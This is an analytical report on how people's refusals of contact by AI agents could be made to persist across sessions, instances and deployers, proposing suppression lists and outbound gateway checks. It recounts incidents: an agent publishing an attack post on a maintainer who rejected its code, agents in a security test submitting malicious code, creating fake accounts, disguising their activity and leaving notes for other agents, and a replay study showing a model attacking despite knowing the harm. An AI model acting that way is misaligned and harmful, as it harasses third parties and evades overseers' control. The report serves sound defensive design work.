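# Making a refusal to deal with AI agents last across sessions, instances and deployers

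## What would it take for a refusal to bind AI agents?

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that takes actions, such as sending email or submitting code, without a person approving each step. Agents use the same language models as chatbots but run in a loop, which lets them act while the user is looking elsewhere (KSL, *AI agents are only as good as the personal information you share*). For example, a chatbot can help draft an email, while an agent can receive a coworker's message, work out what its user might want to say and send the reply (Ortutay, 2026, *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy*).

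The coworker in that example never chose to correspond with software. The coworker is a third party, meaning someone the agent affects who neither uses nor runs it. A third party can tell an agent to stop, which is called an opt-out or refusal. But the agent that received the opt-out may be gone an hour later, and other agents never received it. An opt-out that holds only as long as a particular agent complies is a request. It is binding if software blocks the contact it forbids, or if someone identifiable is penalized for making that contact.

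### The maintainer and the four repeat contacts

Suppose a volunteer maintains a small open-source library that other programs use to read dates. A company called Alder runs an agent that looks for bugs in public code and offers fixes. The agent opens a pull request (a proposed change that the maintainer has to review) and emails her when she does not answer. She replies that she wants no code or messages from AI agents. The agent apologises and withdraws the change.

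Alder is the deployer, the person or organisation that sets up and runs an agent. The model provider is the company that makes the underlying AI model, and it is often a different firm. OpenAI (2026), for example, sells Presence, a product that other enterprises use to deploy agents that answer questions and resolve issues. A session is a single run of the agent, such as the one in which Alder's agent found the bug, wrote to the maintainer and read her answer. When a session ends, the agent keeps only what it saved outside the model. Each running copy of the agent is an instance, and Alder may run fifty at once. Organisations now commonly share agents among their staff. OpenAI's *Introducing workspace agents in ChatGPT* (2026) describes agents that a team builds once, uses together and leaves running in the cloud while the team is away.

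The maintainer cannot see any of this. As far as she knows, she told "the AI" to stop. Four kinds of contact may still follow:

1. Alder's agent contacts her again in a later session.
2. Another instance that Alder runs contacts her.
3. A second deployer, Birch, contacts her with an agent that runs on the same model as Alder's.
4. A third deployer, Cedar, contacts her with an agent that runs on another provider's model.

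We can reasonably test anything meant to make a refusal last by asking which of these four repeat contacts it prevents, how it prevents them, and whom it burdens. For example, the maintainer could stop all four by closing her project to strangers, but she would also lose every human newcomer.

Her refusal covers Birch and Cedar because she refused AI agents in general. If she had refused only Alder's agents, Birch and Cedar would be free to approach her, just as a rival firm's salesman may ring the bell the day after a householder sends one away. But Birch and Cedar have had no way to learn of her refusal, so the first problem is how to tell them about it, and only then whether they obey it.

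The maintainer is invented, but people who dealt with the AI Village (a public experiment with AI agents) or the plotting library matplotlib have been in much the same position.

### Why the refusal lapses

A model's weights, the numbers set during training that determine its output, do not change during a conversation. The maintainer's reply goes into the context, the text the model works from when it produces its next output. Alder's agent stopped because her words were in that text. The context ends with the session, and however well the model behaved, the next session pairs the same weights with a new context that does not contain her message.

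Only information stored outside the model can carry over to a later session: notes that the agent saved, the standing prompt that the deployer uses to open each session, or a database that the agent's software consults. All of these belong to one deployer. Even for that deployer, a note helps only if a later session loads it.

| Repeat contact | What the new agent shares with the one she refused | Who could carry the refusal across |
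|---|---|---|
| Same agent, later session | Weights, prompt, databases, saved notes | Alder |
| Another instance, same deployer | Weights, plus whatever records Alder gives all its instances | Alder |
| Another deployer, same model | Weights | The model provider, or someone outside |
| Another deployer, another model | Nothing | Only someone outside: a registry, a platform, a lawmaker, the refuser |

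The memory that consumer agents now have does not change this much. Meta's *Introducing Muse*, which announces the personal agent the company released in September 2026, promises that Muse will remember what matters to its user, including friends' dietary restrictions when it sends dinner invitations. Each user's Muse keeps its data on its own cloud machine, which no one else's agent can reach. This is sensible security, but it also means that if one Muse records a stranger's refusal, the record stays with that Muse.

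Training a refusal into a model's weights looks like a poor way to deliver one person's refusal, although providers do train on conversations. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) reports that Meta can by default use the queries people send to its models, though users can switch this off. The refusal would take effect only when the provider next trains a model, one message is a tiny part of the data, and nothing guarantees that the model will recall it when the maintainer's address comes up. Training may well teach a model to respect refusals in general, which is worth having, but an agent would still need to find out who has refused.

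A better option for a provider that hosts its own model is to check requests from Alder and Birch as they pass through its servers. If the provider publishes its weights for others to run, it can't check the requests sent to those copies.

### Five requirements

Cedar's agent is the hardest case because it shares nothing with Alder's. Five requirements must be met for the maintainer's reply to stop Cedar's email from going out.

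1. Software must be able to read the refusal. The maintainer wrote a sentence in an email thread. Language models read sentences well, but Cedar's agent has no reason to open Alder's correspondence, and ordinary software cannot reliably compare "please hold off with the bots" with an outgoing message. A refusal that stays in prose reaches the readers of that thread.

2. The refusal must name her by identifiers that agents will meet. She has two email addresses, a user name on a code-hosting site and a project with a name of its own. If she lists only the address she wrote from, an agent that finds the other one will check the list, get no match and send its message.

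3. Someone's software must look the refusal up before contact. A complete and accurate list changes nothing if Cedar never consults it. It helps little more if Cedar consults it after she complains, because by then the message has already taken her time.

4. Someone must be able to trace the agent to the deployer who answers for it. This is attribution. Without it the maintainer has nobody to complain to and no court or regulator has anybody to fine. She can block the account that wrote to her, and the deployer can open another.

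5. A block or a penalty must follow a breach. If neither does, careful deployers will comply and careless ones will not, and it was mostly the careless ones she needed protection from. Resy, a restaurant-booking service, has chosen a penalty: Axios reports that it will delete the accounts of people who use automated agents. The threat has some force because the user presumably wants to keep the account.

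How much each requirement matters depends on the mechanism. A penalty requires attribution, because someone has to be penalized. A filter that discards messages from agents can work without identifying the sender, but it has to detect that the sender is an agent, which is hard when the agent writes from a person's own account.

Much of the technology for this already exists in consumer agents. Meta runs a separate program called Sentinel beside each Muse, and Sentinel must approve anything Muse does before it reaches the internet. It can allow an action, block it or ask the user. A check for third parties' refusals belongs there, because it would run before contact and outside the model proposing the action. Meta's announcement describes Sentinel asking the user for permission, but no step that takes account of what the recipient wants.

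### What the maintainer has and has not refused

She has refused contact, which is separate from refusing the use of her content or personal data. She may be glad for agents to read her documentation, since she then gets fewer questions, and still want no email from them. A novelist might accept email from agents but not want them to read her books. The two refusals need different mechanisms, because a check on outgoing messages can't detect an agent that only reads.

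An AI agent can read what a person has written without ever contacting them. When OpenAI's dots, personal agents launched three weeks after Muse, have no task, they look for ways to help their owners. During that time, their connections to the owner's apps are read-only, according to Riley (2026), in *OpenAI launches Dots, always-on AI agents in ChatGPT*, so a dot can read what a third party wrote to its owner but cannot send that person a message. Krištopaitytė (2026), in *Meta Muse AI agent raises privacy fears for non-users*, also objects to Muse because of data. Meta's 3.9 billion users could feed the agent's memory of their friends, family and contacts, and for those people, Krištopaitytė writes, "There's no way to opt out." An opt-out from contact would not keep their data out of the agent's memory.

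Users have a separate form of control over their own agents. Keverenge (2026) reports in *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent* that owners of dots can write Custom Rules that block an action or require approval for it. A considerate owner could use such a rule to keep a dot away from the maintainer, but the maintainer cannot write the rule herself and has no way to know whether anyone has.

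These controls also take up the user's attention. Meta executives told Axios that people who have to approve every small action start approving by reflex, so Muse requests approval for sensitive actions and goes ahead with lower-risk tasks that the user has already authorised. Any scheme that relies on the user to honour a stranger's refusal has the same problem, and the user has less reason to consider the stranger's interests than their own.

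### The arithmetic of refusing

If the maintainer has to refuse separately each deployer whose agents might contact her, a thousand deployers at two minutes per refusal would take her about 33 hours. If all of them consult one shared list, she can refuse once, in two minutes. She also usually cannot address a deployer she has never heard of, so most separate refusals would come after an unwanted contact. If deployers do not carry a refusal across their own sessions, she has to repeat it in each session, with no limit on the number of repetitions.

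A shared list saves even more steps when there are many refusers. If R refusers each notify N deployers separately, they make R × N statements. With a shared list, each refuser adds one entry and each deployer connects its software to the list once, for a total of R + N steps. For 10,000 refusers and 1,000 deployers, that is 11,000 steps instead of 10 million.

The shared list moves the remaining work to the deployers, who have to check every intended contact, and to whoever keeps the list accurate. It also binds only those who consult it. If nine in ten of the thousand deployers do, the maintainer still has to refuse the other hundred one at a time, and deployers who skip the list are probably also the most likely to ignore a direct refusal from her.

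### The agents of autumn 2026

Until recently, most people with this problem maintained software or ran websites. With Meta's Muse and OpenAI's dots, anyone who sells a bicycle or answers email may have it too. Meta released Muse in the United States on September 8, 2026, free for most uses. It sends email, fills out forms and negotiates, and it keeps working after the user closes the app. Dots followed on September 29 for some paying ChatGPT subscribers. Each dot has its own cloud computer and can reach more than 4,000 apps, Riley reports. *Dots are OpenAI's new personal agents* (Bonifacic, 2026) reports that one user will soon be able to control several. Ortutay quotes an essay in which Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, wrote that everyone will have an agent working "24/7 on your behalf". If anything like that happens, nearly everyone will be dealing with many agents that act for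 other people.

An early case shows how little the people on either side of a deal may know. In late September 2026 Matt Robb, a content creator in Toronto, let Muse handle the sale of a keyboard on Facebook Marketplace. Within a day a buyer was standing outside Robb's house late at night. *An AI agent sent a stranger to a man's house* (Sataua, 2026) recounts that, without Robb's knowledge, Muse had agreed a deal, given out his address and sent the message "Yep, I'm here!" from his account when the buyer arrived.

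Robb later learned that the address went out because he had granted an "always allow" permission when he connected Muse to his Marketplace profile, KSL reports. He had assumed the agent would still check with him first. In another sale, Muse apparently indicated that he would take $100 less than his minimum, and Meta acknowledged the pricing error.

The buyer had not refused to deal with AI agents, so the agent did not breach an opt-out. But a filter that recognises agents by their accounts would have let the messages through, because they came from Robb's own account. The agent also went below the minimum price set by Robb, its own user. A stranger's refusal, passed to the model as one more instruction, would hardly be safer, which is a reason to want a block in software outside the model.

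Muse also makes it less clear who the deployer is. The user sets the goals and grants the permissions, while Meta makes the model, runs the machine and operates Sentinel. If each user counts as a deployer, N is the number of people who use the app, and separate refusals are hopeless. If Meta counts as the deployer, N is one for all of Muse, and a single list that every Sentinel checked could keep every Muse away from the maintainer. A lasting refusal is therefore easier to build when agents are concentrated in a few large companies, at least for the agents those companies host. The list would not stop a dot, which runs on OpenAI's model and machines, unless OpenAI checked it too.

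## What has happened when people told agents to stop?

The detailed accounts of people refusing to deal with AI agents come from experiments and open-source software, because refusals are easiest to study where the agents' logs and code submissions are public. Readers can trace a refusal from the person who made it to the agent that received it, and sometimes further.

### AI Village, December 2025

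Sage, an American non-profit, runs the AI Village. Each agent has its own computer and email account, and they all share a group chat. On December 22, 2025, the ten agents then in the village received a new goal, to do random acts of kindness. In the opening message, reproduced in AI Digest's *Do random acts of kindness!* (2025), they were told to do as many as they could by the end of the week, to work on different ideas in parallel, and to count an act only if the recipient confirmed that it was welcome.

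Several agents chose to send thank-you emails to strangers. On the first day, Claude Opus 4.5 sent 11 and Claude Haiku 4.5 sent 24. The tally was 118 acts on December 24 and 157 on Christmas Day, though AI Digest doesn't make clear whether it covers Haiku alone or the whole group. By then the agents had one confirmed positive response, from a chair-caning business in Canada, and it was the only one that counted under the rule in the opening message.

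Willison (2025), in *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop "act of kindness"*, used the village's logs to reconstruct one of these emails, sent to Rob Pike, who co-created the programming language Go. Opus got Pike's address from the record of a code change on the code-hosting site GitHub, using a trick that works even when people hide the address on their profile. Hiding an address arguably signals that a person doesn't want mail from strangers, but no agent treated it as a refusal.

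Opus then took four short sessions to email Pike. The first ended after it typed the address, the second after the subject line and the third after the body. It sent the email in the fourth, six minutes after the first log entry. At the end of each unfinished session, Opus wrote down what was left to do, and the next session continued from there. A refusal saved in the same way would presumably have carried over too.

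At least two recipients wrote back to object. Guido van Rossum, the creator of Python, replied "Stop." Dan Abramov, a software developer, asked Opus to "communicate to the entire village" that spamming people is not a kindness, and to confirm that it had raised the subject. Van Rossum's reply went to one agent, and it was unclear whether it applied to the other nine. Abramov evidently saw that problem, but his request still depended on the agent that had just spammed him to pass the message on.

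The two refusals probably did not stop the emails, because Opus most likely found both replies at 18:10 on December 26, ten minutes after the deployer banned such emails. AI Digest's account of the week, which was written by Claude Sonnet 4.5 and carries a warning about possible inaccuracies, places both replies at 18:10 on December 25, a day before the ban. But according to the logs that Willison extracted, Opus emailed van Rossum at 18:28 UTC that day (10:28 a.m. Pacific time), so he cannot have replied by 18:10. One agent also remarked that the two complaints validated a "new policy", which must therefore have existed already.

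Public anger led the team to ban unsolicited email. Adam Binksmith, the village's co-creator, said in a reply to Willison's article that the team acted because Pike had posted a furious message about the email on the social network Bluesky and because other people's reactions were worse than the team had expected. The team changed the agents' standing prompt and also messaged them directly, telling them not to email anyone who had not contacted them first. The ban came at 18:00 on December 26, less than 24 hours after Opus wrote to Pike.

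At 18:37 Binksmith extended the ban to pull requests and comments on GitHub. By then the agents had begun preparing code contributions as their next act of kindness. Without the second ban, maintainers who objected to thank-you notes might have received code to review instead, which takes far longer to deal with than an email.

The ban applied to all ten agents, even though they ran on models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek. Because it covered every stranger, it also protected people who had never complained, and nobody had to keep a list of names or check addresses against one.

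But it was an instruction, and no software would have blocked an email that broke it. Willison at first thought that Sage should have disabled the email accounts, then realised that this would not have been enough. The agents had free use of a computer and could have opened a webmail account elsewhere, so someone also had to tell them not to.

The agents complied and stopped their campaigns. They wrote a guide to consent-based kindness and built a web form where people could ask for help. They asked Binksmith to approve the form and spent the afternoon checking for an answer, which never came. The goal ended that day, so this shows only that the agents obeyed for a few hours after the person who sets their goals had told them off.

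Sage had also had an earlier warning. In a post on November 21, five weeks before the ban, the project said that four Claude agents had sent about 300 emails to charities and game journalists in two weeks. Most contained factual errors or inventions. The agents had also made up most of the addresses, so many of the emails reached no one. Binksmith conceded that the team should probably have changed the prompt then.

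Willison and Binksmith disagree about how much harm the emails did. Binksmith wanted to learn how well agents perform real tasks, which requires some access to the real world, and thought the emails would waste very little of anyone's time. Willison objects to any unsolicited email that no human has reviewed, however accurate it is. Binksmith is probably right that one experiment wastes little of each recipient's time. That defence gets weaker as more deployers use it, because each can say its own email takes little time, while the recipient gets all of them.

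### matplotlib, February 2026

Pike's complaint reached the right people quickly because the email included the village's web address. Some readers still blamed Anthropic, which had no part in the experiment, although its model had signed the message. Scott Shambaugh, who helps maintain the plotting library matplotlib, had no such address to follow.

In February 2026 an agent called MJ Rathbun opened a pull request meant to speed up matplotlib. The agent ran on OpenClaw, software that lets a language model act unattended through a computer and online accounts. The project had reserved the task as an easy start for new developers. Mossdorf reports in *WTF* that Shambaugh closed the pull request, explaining that "this issue is intended for human contributors".

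The agent responded to this refusal by publishing a blog post attacking him, "Gatekeeping in Open Source: The Scott Shambaugh Story". It accused him of turning down a 36% speed improvement only because an AI had written it, even though he had contributed a 25% improvement of his own. The agent then linked to the post in the pull request's discussion. A day later it published an apology and promised to read projects' guidelines more carefully, but the attack stayed online.

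Shambaugh's refusal kept the code out, because a pull request needs a maintainer's approval, but it gave him no control over what the agent wrote about him elsewhere. The refusal also covered only one task in one project, and no other agent had reason to read the thread.

In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, a series on his blog, The Shamblog, Shambaugh used the agent's public GitHub activity to work out how it had been running. It was active at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours from a Tuesday evening to a Friday morning, and published the attack eight hours in. Afterwards it kept submitting code to other projects. This did not breach Shambaugh's refusal, but each of those projects had to deal with the agent for itself, and the agent's promise to read guidelines helped only projects that had written some.

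Shambaugh asked the agent's owner to come forward, anonymously if they liked, and six days after the attack someone did. In a statement quoted on The Shamblog, the deployer calls the agent a "social experiment" to see whether it could contribute to scientific software. Scheduled reminders prompted it to look for bugs, submit fixes and answer comments. The deployer's messages to it were mostly five to ten words long. When it reported that someone had commented on its work, the deployer usually replied, "you respond, dont ask me".

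The deployer denied ordering the attack or reading it before publication. But the agent did tell the deployer, the one person who could have stopped it, about the negative feedback on the matplotlib pull request. The deployer told it, "you should act more professional", and left it running for six more days. Shambaugh never got an explanation for why it was left running.

The agent later argued in a GitHub comment that an owner can do little to correct an autonomous agent beyond adding a note to its prompt, but its own owner could have switched it off on any of those six days. Shambaugh thought the comment was confused.

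The deployer had also switched between several models from several providers, so that no single company could see everything the agent was doing. This complicates the idea of having model providers carry refusals from one deployer to the next. If one provider had recorded Shambaugh's refusal and checked requests against it, the agent could have continued on another provider's model, even if its deployer wasn't trying to evade the check.

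How far the agent acted on its own remains uncertain. Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent wrote and published the attack without direction, a 20% chance that the deployer ordered or approved it, and a 5% chance that a human was pretending to be an agent. His evidence for autonomy is the speed of the research and writing, the invented facts, the round-the-clock activity and the apology, which a troll would have had little reason to write. The agent also loaded a file of standing instructions in every session, which included a line against standing down when it was right. Either the deployer wrote that line or the agent added it while editing the file. The deployer did not know when it had appeared.

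The main evidence on the other side is that the deployer was anonymous and had good reason to play down their role. The only public logs show what the agent did on GitHub, and the published instructions could be invented. Someone also created a cryptocurrency token named after the agent within two hours of the story spreading, which would have given a deployer a motive, although Shambaugh suspects outside opportunists created it.

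He argues that the answer makes little difference to the victims, since either way this kind of harassment is now easy to carry out and hard to trace. But the answer does affect the remedy. If the agent acted alone, software on the deployer's side that checked outgoing posts and messages might have caught the attack. If the deployer wanted the attack, they would have turned the check off, and only someone outside could have stopped it.

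Shambaugh asked the deployer to shut the agent down and asked GitHub's staff to preserve the agent's account as a public record. The account then went inactive. He does not say whether the deployer or GitHub was responsible. Since the deployer never gave a name, nobody could tell if that person started again with a new agent.

### The UK AI Security Institute's test, July 2026

In July 2026, agents deployed by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, tried to deceive a maintainer. AISI had set them a security challenge inside a simulated network to measure how capable they were. According to its *Incident Report* (2026), AISI ran the challenge 122 times with seven models. In 10 of those runs, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations on the live internet. AISI counted 19 such acts, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by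 OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Mythos 5 was responsible for nine of the 10 runs, about one in five of the 43 it took part in, as Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms.

In the most serious case, an agent submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and created several fake accounts to pressure a maintainer to approve it. The maintainer refused. When someone publicly challenged the submission, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless and considered continuing under a new identity.

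In this test, one agent left messages on a public website for others working on the same challenge, explaining how to reuse the accounts and materials it had created. Later agents found the messages and used them. Nobody had built a channel for passing on refusals, and the agents used the website to pass on ways to continue instead.

The maintainer's refusal kept the code out of the project but did not stop the agents, which were active from July 25 to July 28. The institute's security staff stopped them after noticing unusual data leaving a test system, and terminated every run within an hour of the alert. GitHub later helped remove what the agents had left behind and notify the users they had dealt with.

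The conditions were far from ordinary use. UK AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the providers' filters against cyber misuse. In some runs a faulty prompt led the agent to believe the challenge had no solution within its limits, and nobody had told the agents to leave outsiders alone. The institute found no resulting real-world harm. It couldn't establish whether the agent had known it was dealing with real people, so a better-informed agent might have stopped.

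In October 2026 Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues at the institute tested that possibility in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. During long tasks, the agent's software replaces the full record with a summary, and the model continues from that. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted its malicious code and added statements that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. They then let the model continue for up to 50 turns, with simulated responses in place of the internet.

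Mythos 5 still attacked in every sample, even with 16 such additions. After about four additions on average, the model said more often than not, when the researchers asked it directly, that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. It still attacked when it went back to working on the task.

The researchers then added a section to the summary with an explicit instruction not to attack. Mythos 5 still attacked in 3 of 25 samples. With so few samples, the true rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 31%.

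A deployer who stores a refusal for later sessions would need it to survive in summaries, among other places. Facts about the other person changed nothing, whereas a plain prohibition stopped the attack in 22 of 25 samples. A saved note that a maintainer "was unhappy with the pull request" may therefore be much less effective than one that forbids further contact. Even the prohibition failed about one time in eight, which is too often for a third party to rely on it. Järviniemi and colleagues point out that such limits would often be in the system prompt or the user's instructions instead, and a model might follow them better there.

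The problem extended beyond Mythos 5. Six of the seven models in the replay often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, they said that attacking would cause harm; only Claude Opus 5.5 never did. In a separate set of 100 simulated scenarios, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of samples, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, and Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 in none. The newer Anthropic models attacked less, but they also suspected more often that someone was testing their alignment, so the researchers could not tell how much of the improvement would carry over to real use. GPT-6 Astra's figure is also hard to interpret because the model said in 89% of samples that its tool results were fabricated.

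When Mythos 5 did not complete an attack, the reasons given were mostly practical obstacles, such as being unable to open an account, whereas for Opus 5 and several other models they were mostly that an attack would be harmful or outside the task. An obstacle outside the model can stop an attack whether or not the model objects to it, and such obstacles apparently stopped most of the attacks that Mythos 5 did not complete.

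All of these results come from security challenges, where the task is to attack something. They don't measure how often an agent that sends sales emails would ignore a "no", and the replay included no one asking an agent to stop. They do show that a model can have the relevant facts in its context, state them correctly when asked, and still act against them.

### How far the refusals carried

The AI Village is the only case in which several agents stopped doing what people had objected to. They stopped because a single deployer controlled all ten and chose to act. The UK AI Security Institute had the same control and used it within an hour, but in response to its own alarm. MJ Rathbun's deployer could have acted just as quickly but let six days pass. All three deployers could stop their agents easily, so the outcome depended on whether they noticed the problem and cared about it.

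These cases can't show how common either response is, because people write about refusals that go wrong and have little reason to write about an agent that stops when asked.

They also provide little evidence about repeat contact from other deployers, because no second deployer ever received any of these refusals. Sage's promise binds only Sage. Within two months of the village's ban on unsolicited code, MJ Rathbun, another deployer's agent, was submitting code to strangers on the same website.

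## How can one deployer make a refusal reach all its agents?

Alder runs the agent that wrote to the maintainer, so it can stop all fifty of its instances from contacting her again if it stores her refusal where every instance will read it. It could leave the refusal in the conversation, save it in a memory file, write it into the standing prompt, or add it to a suppression list, a record of people who have refused. None of these reaches Birch or Cedar, so Alder can prevent at most the first two repeat contacts, by the same agent in a later session and by another Alder instance.

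### The conversation and the memory file

A refusal recorded only in the conversation prevents none of the four. It can fail even within one long session if the agent's software summarizes the conversation and leaves the refusal out.

A memory file lasts longer. OpenClaw, the software behind MJ Rathbun, is a good example because its default instructions are public. Bau Lab's *OpenClaw AI Agents* explains that its agents have their own workspace, files and memory. In July 2026, OpenClaw's *AGENTS.md template*, the instruction file a new agent starts with, contained the lines "You wake up fresh each session. These files are your continuity." By late November, OpenClaw had replaced them with a warning that "mental notes do not survive a restart".

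The November template has three kinds of file. Daily notes are a raw log. USER.md holds the user's lasting preferences, written as commands starting with words like "Always" or "Never". MEMORY.md holds other lasting facts and decisions. The maintainer is not the user, so her refusal would probably go into MEMORY.md as a fact. A fact is weaker than a command, since Mythos 5 attacked despite added facts and usually held back only when explicitly told not to attack.

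The agent is also supposed to load MEMORY.md only in direct chats with its user. The reason given in the July version is that the file holds personal information that must not leak to strangers. The rule is sensible, but it means the refusal is missing whenever the agent is in a group chat with the person who refused. Scheduled jobs that run in isolation from the main session would presumably start without the file too.

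The agent can also delete the refusal when it tidies its memory. Every few days it reviews its recent notes, copies what seems worth keeping into the long-term files and deletes outdated entries. The template doesn't say that a refusal from March still applies in September, so the agent may delete it as outdated. If the agent never copies the refusal out of the daily notes, it will stop seeing the refusal sooner, because only recent notes load at startup.

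The agent may also be free to edit these files. MJ Rathbun's personality file, which The Shamblog reproduces, contained the words "This file is yours to evolve" and an instruction to tell the user about any change, yet the deployer lost track of some lines. An agent with that much freedom could delete a refusal without anyone noticing.

At best, the memory file prevents the first repeat contact, but usually not the second, because each instance has its own notes. Lecture slides from UT Austin note that memory kept on one machine "outlives your session and nobody else's". They recommend storing facts about a software project in a file that travels with the code, so that every agent working on it reads them. Alder needs a similar record of refusals that all fifty instances load.

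### The standing prompt

Every instance starts with the standing prompt, so if Alder adds "Do not contact anyone who has asked AI agents not to contact them", the rule reaches all fifty at once. It prevents the first two repeat contacts as long as the model follows it and has information on who has refused.

Model providers want their models to follow such rules. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave. It lets a company that builds a product on Claude restrict what Claude does by default and stop users from lifting the restriction. Claude should generally comply if a legitimate business could plausibly have a reason for the rule. So if one of Alder's staff told the agent to email the maintainer anyway, Claude should decline.

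The rule above contains no names, though, so a new instance can't tell from it who has refused. Alder could list the names in the prompt, but OpenClaw allows only 4,000 characters for USER.md. A line with "Never contact" and an email address takes about 40, so the file could hold roughly 100 people if it held nothing else. Other systems accept far longer prompts, but the model would have to process ten thousand addresses every time it ran, and anyone who got the agent to repeat its prompt would get all of them. The AI Village avoided this problem with a one-sentence ban on all unsolicited email, but a company whose business depends on writing to strangers won't do that.

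A standing prompt is also only an instruction, which an agent may not always follow. In its documentation for Claude Code, a programming agent, Anthropic explains that Claude treats instruction files and its own notes as "context, not enforced configuration". Specific, concise instructions get more consistent results, which implies that results vary. To block an action whatever Claude decides, Anthropic recommends a hook, which is the developer's own code that runs before the agent uses a tool.

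A person who approves each message could also catch a mistake, but agents now ask for approval less often. In July, OpenClaw's template told agents to ask before sending any email or public post. The November version requires them to ask only about outbound actions that the user did not request. If Alder's user has asked for "outreach to maintainers", the message to the maintainer who refused might go out without anyone at Alder seeing it.

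### An outbound check, step by step

An outbound check is ordinary software outside the model that compares each contact an agent is about to make with the suppression list and blocks any that match. Suppose the maintainer's address is dana@example.org, her user name is dreyes and her library is called daybook. She answers Alder's agent with "please hold off with the bots".

1. The refusal arrives. She might send it by email, in the pull request's discussion, through a form or by phone. Alder needs a program that collects messages from all of these and runs whether or not an agent is in session. Otherwise her reply sits in an inbox until some agent opens it, while other instances go on writing to her.

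2. Software recognises it. A keyword filter catches "Stop" and "unsubscribe" but misses her sentence. A language model would probably catch it. This model needs no tools, because all it has to do is decide whether the message is a refusal and how far it extends: to one agent, to all of Alder's agents, or to Alder altogether. If it records a refusal by mistake, Alder loses a contact. If it misses one, somebody who asked for peace gets another message. Doubtful cases should therefore go on the list until a person has looked at them. If 200 people a year refuse and the model misses three in a hundred, Alder will still bother six of them again.

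3. Software normalises her identifiers, meaning that it converts them to a standard form so that different spellings match. It changes capitals to small letters, removes the display name from an email address and adds the country code to a phone number. It also adds "dreyes" and "daybook", which Alder knows already because its agent used them to find her.

4. Software writes the entry to a single list that covers all fifty instances. The entry includes the date, the scope and her exact words, so that a person can check it later. Agents can add entries but cannot delete them.

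5. Software consults the list before every email, comment or call. For this to work, the agents must not hold the passwords to Alder's email, phone and code-hosting accounts. A separate program, the gateway, holds them. An agent hands the gateway a finished message, and the gateway looks up every recipient, including those copied in, then either sends the message or returns an error. It has to do this at the moment of sending, because a message written at 10:00 may still be in a queue when the refusal arrives at 10:05. If the list is unavailable, the gateway should hold the message.

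This prevents the first two repeat contacts for every identifier on the list and every account behind the gateway, whatever the model outputs. It also keeps working if Alder switches to another provider's model. Most of the burden falls on Alder, which has to build the gateway, maintain the list and accept some wrongly blocked messages. The maintainer has to refuse once, and again for each identifier the software misses.

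Meta's Sentinel could run such a check, and OpenAI's counterpart perhaps could too. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) lists "a separate check before dots act" among the protections for owners' information and decisions. Extending the check to strangers' refusals would require a new list and a new rule, but probably no new architecture.

### What gets past the check

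The list now contains dana@example.org, dreyes and daybook. Some of the ways Alder's agents might still reach her are harder to catch than others.

| Intended contact | Result | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Email to Dana@Example.org | Blocked | The address matches once the capitals are gone |
| Email to dana+bugs@example.org | Blocked only if the software removes the tag after the plus sign | Some mail providers deliver both addresses to one inbox, others don't |
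| Email to d.reyes@university.example | Sent | Nothing on the list connects this address with her |
| Email to a mailing list she reads | Sent | The mailing list has an address of its own |
| Comment on another project that mentions @dreyes | Sent, unless the gateway also reads the text | The site notifies her of the mention |
| Pull request to a library she joined last week | Sent | Alder doesn't know that she maintains it |

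Alder could confirm the refusal and ask for her other addresses, but she would have to give more personal data to a company she has just asked to leave her alone. It could also block every address at university.example without asking her. That would stop the third message, but it would also block messages to thousands of people who never refused.

Some refusals never reach the list because people make them elsewhere, such as on a personal website or in a project's description. Rob Pike complained on Bluesky about the AI Village's email, so a program collecting email replies would have missed his complaint.

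The check also covers only the accounts the gateway controls. An agent with free use of a computer can open new ones, as one did in the UK AI Security Institute's test. Alder therefore has to control what its agents can do on the web too. It can let them read pages but block them from opening accounts or submitting forms, because a contact form is another way to send an email. But much useful work involves filling in forms, and each exception Alder makes for it is a possible way around the list.

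### Is a refusal a prompt injection?

In a prompt injection attack, someone plants instructions in text that an agent will read. A web page might contain, in white letters on a white background, an order to forward the user's last ten emails. Developers defend against this by training models to treat text from outsiders as information, not orders. *On OpenAI's Model Spec* quotes an early form of this rule from the Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave. The rule covered quoted text, file attachments and tool outputs. OpenAI's 2025 *Model Spec* gives malicious instructions hidden in a website as an example of how a model can end up pursuing the wrong goal. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that third-party manipulation has become one of three main categories of risk in the version of October 29, 2026.

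The "hold off" in the maintainer's reply is an instruction from an outsider, so a model that ignored all such instructions would ignore it.

Anthropic's rule is more flexible than that. Claude should act on instructions from its principals, whom Askell and colleagues define as Anthropic, the companies that build on Claude, and users. The maintainer is a non-principal. If an email contains instructions, Claude should not follow them directly, but should take their presence into account when deciding how to carry out its principals' wishes. Askell and colleagues also want Claude to care about the interests and wellbeing of non-principals. In a negotiation, for example, it should be honest and considerate towards the other side without representing them.

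Whether Claude leaves the maintainer alone depends largely on Alder's instructions. If Alder's standing prompt has a rule about refusals, there is no conflict, because Claude can treat her message as a fact and apply the rule to it. If Alder has said nothing about refusals, Claude has to use its judgement, and consideration for her should count in favour of stopping. If Alder has told Claude to follow up three times with everyone who hesitates, her wish conflicts with a principal's instruction. Claude might still leave her alone, but no rule in the constitution requires it to.

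OpenAI's documents leave her in a similar position. *Our approach to the Model Spec* names OpenAI, developers and users as sources of instructions, each with a level of authority. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, which announces the October version, explains that models need good judgement in situations their instructions do not explicitly address. A stranger's refusal is often such a situation. Care is one of the new version's five values, and Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that it includes attending to the circumstances of people affected and following relevant social norms. Leaving people alone when they ask is a fairly basic social norm.

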